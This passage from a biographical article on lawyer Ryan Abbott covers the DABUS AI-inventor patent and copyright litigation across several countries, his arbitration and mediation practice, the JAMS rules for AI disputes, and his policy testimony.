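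In 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly. It rejected DABUS as inventor but allowed Thaler to be named instead, because a person qualifies as the inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI's data processing, recognise the result as an invention and apply for the patent. The project lists Switzerland among the places where it has a granted application, but the court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) states only that examination must resume. Both rulings help people who want to patent what their AI systems produce, but they reject the central idea of Abbott's 2016 article, that the law should recognise the computer as the inventor.

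The European Patent Office had first refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in January 2020. Its appeal board upheld the refusal in December 2021, in *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* and a parallel decision on the container. The board remarked that it knew of no case law preventing the owner or user of such a machine from naming himself as the inventor. Thaler, represented by a Swiss firm, therefore named himself in a divisional application, but again attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the invention.

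A second appeal board dismissed that case on 5 February 2026. In the European Patent Office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), the board agreed that a person can in principle be the inventor of something developed with AI. But it found that Thaler's form and addendum contradicted each other, so it was unclear whom he was naming. Three weeks before the hearing, he had offered a form with only his own name on it. The board refused to consider it because he could have filed it much earlier. At the previous stage, the chairman had twice invited Thaler's side to make a new request, but they had declined. The new form might well have solved the naming problem, though the office would still have had to examine the invention.

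By March 2026 the project had also lost without further appeal in Japan, Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. It was still challenging refusals in Canada, Brazil, South Korea, New Zealand and China.

India's patent office refused the application on 15 April 2026. In India, an inventor must be a person who can hold and transfer rights, and owning the AI system or its code does not make someone the inventor, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). The office also found the container obvious, which undercuts the early British result that went the other way on the same invention.

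Thaler appealed to the Delhi High Court, where the advocate Ankit Sahni argued for him that the Indian Patents Act does not expressly require a human inventor. On 30 July 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh asked the patent office to respond, as Thyagarajan reported in *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?*. Even if the court accepts an AI as the inventor, Thaler will not get a patent unless he also overturns the finding that the invention was obvious.

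### The copyright case

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine, as author and himself as owner. The US Copyright Office refused in 2019 because no human had created the work, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023.

Abbott argued the appeal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in September 2024 and lost in March 2025. The judges reasoned that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a surviving spouse or child can inherit certain rights. The judges admitted that no single provision settles the matter. Married women in the nineteenth century, for instance, could be authors even when the law barred them from owning copyrights. The judges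 based their conclusion on the Act as a whole and on the Copyright Office's human authorship rule, adopted before Congress passed the Act in 1976.

As a fallback, Thaler argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The judges would not consider this argument because he had raised it only in court, after repeatedly telling the Copyright Office that the work lacked "traditional human authorship". As in the British patent case, the facts that made this a clear test of machine authorship also prevented Thaler from winning on easier grounds.

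In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a work can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". He argued that the Copyright Office had added words to the Copyright Act that Congress never wrote, and that the Act already allows nonhuman authors. He also warned that the appeal ruling could leave photographs without copyright protection, Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

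The government replied that a company is only "considered" the author of what its employees create, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*. It added that nobody in the photography cases had claimed the camera was the author. The camera point answers Abbott's warning well, because a photographer can claim authorship by choosing the pose and the scene. Corporate authorship is the better argument for Abbott because it shows that a legal author need not be human, but it still depends on a person having made the work.

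On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without comment. The refusal left the appeal court's decision in force but was not a ruling on who was right, although Bomboy wrote that the justices had agreed with the government.

### Whether DABUS worked alone

No court has established that DABUS invented anything unaided. The UK Supreme Court noted that the question had "never been investigated", because the patent office had to take Thaler's account as true. The US patent office did not challenge his account either, and in Australia both sides agreed that Thaler was not the inventor. *DABUS Exited with Fatal Exception* (2022), a post on the Australian patent blog Patentology, called the system an "(alleged)" AI inventor.

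Thaler says he gave DABUS only general knowledge of the field, did not set it a particular problem, and left it to recognise that its results were new and important. The European board thought that developing an invention with AI always requires some human input. The German judges wrote in 2024 that, on current scientific knowledge, no system searches for inventions without human preparation or influence. The Swiss judges found that Thaler had helped supply data and train DABUS, and that he had recognised the results as an invention, contrary to his claim that the machine did so.

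He has disputed that he prompted DABUS. "DABUS is not a prompting system," he told R&D World, adding that nobody in Germany had asked him whether the description was correct. But the German judgment shows that the wording came from a request made on his behalf.

Abbott had a reason to bring the cases early, even if DABUS had more help than Thaler says. He had found that companies using AI in research had almost no case law to guide them, and he told Law360 that human contributions would become "increasingly challenging to determine". Because the facts were assumed, judges could rule directly on whether an applicant may name a machine as the inventor. But most companies need to know how much a person must do to count as the inventor, and they were unlikely to learn that from a case built on no human contribution.

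That question has since become more pressing. In February 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI reported that the AI model GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had designed and run more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins and had cut the cost of making them by 40% from the previous benchmark. People improved the reagents and decided what the model could read, but GPT-5 proposed an important reagent change before it was given the research behind that benchmark. According to R&D World, nobody filed a patent on the result, while other companies were patenting AI-assisted discoveries and listing their human scientists as the inventors.

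## Mediation, arbitration and public advice, and his posts in 2026

While Abbott was arguing Thaler's cases in court, he was also building a practice resolving disputes privately. He works as a mediator, a neutral person who helps the parties reach their own settlement, and as an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision binds them.

A contract can provide for both mediation and arbitration. Under JAMS's (2024) model clause for AI disputes, the parties go to arbitration only if mediation fails. A mediator usually meets each side alone and learns what it would accept. An arbitrator hears evidence and normally gives written reasons, but cannot discuss the case privately with one side or consider its earlier settlement offers. Under JAMS rules, the mediator cannot also arbitrate the case unless the parties agree.

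CEDR, a London mediation body where Abbott also teaches, describes him as a mediator who starts work well before the parties meet, clearing up misunderstandings and looking for unspoken issues that may be blocking a deal. During the mediation, it says, he gets each side to assess its risks realistically.

### Disputes over drugs and technology

In *Managing disputes in the life sciences*, Abbott, Lack and Perkins (2018) advised companies to look for alternatives to court. They wrote that only about 1–2% of lawsuits in the United States end in a judgment on the merits. In England and Wales, a patent owner who sues for infringement has a 41.8% chance of losing the patent altogether, and a smaller chance of a ruling that it is valid and infringed. Reaching a ruling usually takes more than a year and costs more than a million dollars.

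These figures are a good argument against going to trial, but a weaker one for arbitration. If nearly all lawsuits end without a judgment, the realistic alternative to arbitration is often a settlement that the lawyers negotiate themselves. Abbott also had a professional interest in the advice, since CEDR accredited him as a mediator that year and he joined JAMS four months after the article appeared.

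Life-science disputes are often highly technical and may involve courts in several countries at once, according to *Resolving Life Sciences Disputes Beyond the Courts*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. For example, a small company might license a drug to a large one that promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to develop it but stops after a disappointing trial. Whether the large company broke its promise depends on what the contract required and how bad the trial results were. Someone trained in both law and medicine can follow both questions. JAMS lists disputes over such promises among Abbott's cases, along with disputes about clinical trial enrolment and informed consent.

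Arbitrators have long debated whether a specialist is better than a generalist. Abbott (2024) argued in *How The JAMS Artificial Intelligence Rules Will Improve Dispute Resolution* that in technical cases a specialist will understand the issues sooner and is more likely to reach the right answer. But a specialist may rely on knowledge that neither side has had a chance to challenge. Abbott's own medical training is general, so in a dispute about cancer drugs, for example, it would help him question the experts but not replace them.

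American courts once refused to let arbitrators decide patent disputes, but almost any commercial dispute between private parties can now go to arbitration, according to the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Life Sciences Pharmaceutical Medical Device Field* (2021).

### His practice as a mediator and arbitrator

Abbott joined JAMS in December 2018 to work in London and Los Angeles. He was then a member of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, according to UCLA Alumni, and he later became a fellow, its higher grade. He joined CEDR's panel of mediators in 2024 and became a fellow of the College of Commercial Arbitrators in 2026. He is also on the panels of WIPO and the UK Intellectual Property Office.

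Many of Abbott's cases do not require medical expertise, including disputes listed by JAMS about modelling agencies, commercial leases and cryptocurrency. He has chaired an arbitration appeal panel and served as an emergency arbitrator, who rules on urgent requests before the parties have a regular arbitrator. He also hears sexual assault and harassment cases for American colleges.

Descriptions of his results come mostly from his own profiles. The total at stake in his cases is "tens of millions of dollars" according to his profile in the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) directory, "hundreds of millions of pounds" according to CEDR and "billions of dollars" according to JAMS. Some of the difference may be due to the profiles' ages, and CEDR counts only mediations. These figures don't show how often the parties settled or whether his decisions were good. CEDR's current profile quotes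 one satisfied client's unnamed lawyer about a fee dispute. Mediation and arbitration are usually confidential, so better evidence would be hard to find for anyone in this work.

His professional honours are mainly for intellectual property. Managing Intellectual Property magazine named him one of the 50 most influential people in the field in 2019 and 2021. The IAM Strategy 300, a list of intellectual property strategists, included him each year from 2022 to 2024.

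### The JAMS rules for AI disputes

Abbott and Daniel Garrie, another JAMS arbitrator, created arbitration rules for disputes about AI systems. JAMS brought them into force on 15 April 2024 and revised them on 14 June. Winter-Barker (2024) writes in *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* that JAMS was the first arbitration body to publish such rules. The rules could apply, for example, if a company claims that an AI product it licensed breaks privacy law. They do not govern how arbitrators use AI.

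The main change is in how one side examines the other's AI system. Normally the parties to a dispute hand over relevant material to each other. Under the JAMS rules:

1. The company that owns the system sets up a secure environment and makes the hardware, software, model and training data available there.
2. One or more experts inspect the system, but may not copy or send anything out.
3. If both sides ask, the arbitrator chooses the expert, preferably from a list that JAMS keeps. They share the cost equally unless the arbitrator decides otherwise.
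4. An expert chosen this way answers the arbitrator's questions in a written report and testifies at the hearing.

Winter-Barker pointed out that the opposing company and its lawyers never see the system themselves and have to rely on the experts. Abbott's reason for the restriction was that an AI company's trade secrets may be worth far more than the amount in dispute.

The third step was stricter in the April version, which required the two sides to agree on every expert who gave an opinion on an AI system and had the arbitrator choose if they could not. Abbott defended this in May as a way to avoid "hired guns" and a costly battle between experts. Winter-Barker objected on 27 June that a party could not present its own expert, but JAMS had changed the rule two weeks earlier. The revision gives each side more freedom to make its case but gives up much of the independence that Abbott had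 wanted.

The rules also protect documents. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a standard order lets each side mark material as confidential or highly confidential. Practical Law's *JAMS AI Arbitration Rules and Protective Order* explains that the other company's own staff may not see highly confidential material. Within seven days of the end of the case, including any appeal, everyone must return or destroy what they received. The parties and their lawyers must also keep the arbitration and its result secret, except where the law requires disclosure or someone goes to court over the award.

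Secrecy protects the companies, but it keeps the decisions from guiding anyone else in a field with little case law.

Under the rules' short timetable, each side has at most 75 days after the first conference to gather evidence about the facts, and the hearing must start within 60 days after that. JAMS offers similar fast procedures as an option in its ordinary commercial cases, but here they are the default. Winter-Barker worried that this might be too fast for new and complex questions. The arbitrator can extend the deadlines for good cause, so how much time the rules save will depend on how often arbitrators do so.

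The definition of AI may be broader than it needs to be. It covers any "machine-based system capable of completing tasks that would otherwise require cognition", which is close to the definition in Abbott's 2020 book. Abbott prefers it because the harm an AI causes need not depend on how it was built. Winter-Barker replied that it might cover an ordinary computer storing information, and that a company could then use the inspection rule to withhold its internal systems from the other side. The definition's breadth matters more since the June revision, because JAMS's first rule now applies the AI rules to AI-related disputes even if the parties did not choose them, unless other rules are prescribed.

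### AI that helps decide disputes

A year before the JAMS rules, Abbott and Elliott (2023) wrote about the use of AI by mediators and arbitrators themselves. *Putting the Artificial Intelligence in Alternative Dispute Resolution* ranks these systems by how much they automate, from software that searches the law or drafts documents for a human arbitrator to software that decides the case. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal falls in between. Its software takes in cases and gives the parties a place to negotiate, then passes the dispute to a human if they cannot agree.

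Abbott and Elliott predicted that all dispute resolution outside court would probably use AI at some point. General rules on AI would then apply to mediators and arbitrators too. The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, would treat AI that applies the law to facts as high risk and require human oversight, good data and records of what the system did. European data protection law already gave people a right to refuse some fully automated decisions.

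They welcomed this partly because arbitration has few safeguards of its own. A biased arbitrator is unlikely to admit it and can usually give acceptable reasons for a decision. But researchers can test an AI system for bias by running it on many cases, and its owner can fix or withdraw it. This advantage depends on someone having access to the system. Abbott and Elliott also noted that confidentiality leaves too few past cases to train AI on, a shortage that the JAMS rules will not relieve.

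They cited a 2017 test as evidence of what AI could do. A Cambridge system correctly predicted 87% of outcomes in 775 financial ombudsman cases, compared with 62% for a group of 100 lawyers. But a system that predicts an ombudsman's decisions well will also reproduce the ombudsman's mistakes. They thought AI was less suited to disputes that depend on emotions, a witness's reliability or what counts as "reasonable".

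Arbitrators who use AI might be liable for harm it causes, even when they would not be liable for causing the same harm themselves. Abbott and Elliott thought this could make people design the systems more carefully. But the extra liability could also discourage arbitrators from replacing a biased human process with a fairer automated one. Abbott had worried about a similar effect with self-driving cars.

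In an update, *How AI Rules Will Become ADR Rules*, Abbott and Elliott (2024) reported that judges in more than a dozen US federal courts had issued orders on AI. Some orders banned using AI to prepare filings, and others required lawyers to confirm that a person had checked its output. The California and Florida bars had also issued guidance for lawyers. This evidence supports the prediction only in part, because most of these rules were for courts and reach arbitration mainly through the lawyers who work in both.

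### Advice to governments and international bodies

Abbott's most detailed public advice is his testimony to the US Senate's intellectual property subcommittee on 7 June 2023. In his written statement, Abbott (2023) asked Congress to do the following:

- Define AI by what it can do and regulate conduct whatever technology people use. He criticised the draft EU law for banning social scoring by AI, because officials could score citizens just as offensively with paper and pencil.
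- Amend the Patent Act so that the way an invention came about cannot prevent a patent. This would reverse the result of *Thaler v. Vidal*.
- Name the AI as inventor when no person qualifies, and give the patent to its owner, as he had proposed in 2016.
- Require applicants to disclose when an AI did the work of an inventor.

The disclosures would show the patent office when AI had become the usual way to invent in a field. The office could then refuse a patent for obviousness if a standard AI could easily reproduce the invention. This test is more objective than imagining what a skilled person would think, but the office would need an AI that had not learned about the invention from later publications. The disclosure rule also depends on the change to the Patent Act, since under *Thaler v. Vidal* an applicant who disclosed honestly could lose the patent.

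Abbott was willing to compromise on who is named as the inventor. He told the senators that they could treat the AI's user as the inventor or require no inventor at all, and that either would be better than refusing the patent.

His argument about international competition was weaker. He warned that the United States was at a major disadvantage to countries that allowed patents on AI-generated inventions, and that major foreign markets would probably allow them. But patents are national, so an American company can seek one abroad, as Thaler did, even if the United States refuses it. Foreign companies also face the American rule when they apply in the United States. Of the examples he cited, the Saudi and British cases later went against Thaler, while the German case left a way to patent such inventions.

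Other witnesses disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Elluru (2023), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Ms. Rama Elluru*, called it critical that AI-generated inventions be patentable. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks US for Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Patents* (2023), Google's head of patent policy, Laura Sheridan, told the senators that people were still properly the inventors in the industry's current uses of AI, and she asked for guidance from the patent office.

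Abbott was a member of the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies in 2018 and 2019, in the part that dealt with new technologies. WIPO published his *Documenting Traditional Medical Knowledge* in 2014, which combined his interests in patents and traditional medicine. His profiles also list expert work for the World Health Organization, the United Nations Development Programme and the UK Parliament, but give no details of what he recommended or which house of Parliament he advised.

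He has also co-written policy papers on health, including one in 2021 on how to finance lasting local production of medicines in Africa. Another, which the Brookings Institution published in 2022, argued that democracies would be stronger if they helped every citizen achieve good brain health, according to the abstract on the University of Surrey's page.

### Posts in late 2026

Abbott is Professor of Law and Health Sciences at Surrey, a mediator and arbitrator at JAMS, and a mediator and teacher at CEDR. He also leads the Artificial Inventor Project.

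He also holds an adjunct post at UCLA's medical school, where he has probably been promoted from assistant to associate professor. CEDR's 2025 profile lists him as an assistant professor, but the JAMS profile, which is more recent since it includes his 2026 fellowship, lists him as an associate professor.

He is probably still a partner at Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan, a Los Angeles litigation firm, though this is less clear. JAMS dates the partnership from 2016 to the present, but in their text both JAMS and CEDR write only that he "has served" as a partner. This wording is weak evidence that he left. UCLA Alumni wrote in 2018 that he had joined JAMS "after serving as partner", yet the firm still described him as a partner in June 2023. CEDR's current profile also uses "has served" for his work as a physician and patent attorney, and he is still licensed as both.

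His post at Keystone Law, a British firm, is less well documented. *Abbott, Ryan*, an undated profile from the American Intellectual Property Law Association, calls him a consultant solicitor there. It mentions his appearance in the UK Supreme Court, so it dates from 2023 or later. Neither JAMS nor CEDR lists the post, and he may have left it by late 2026.
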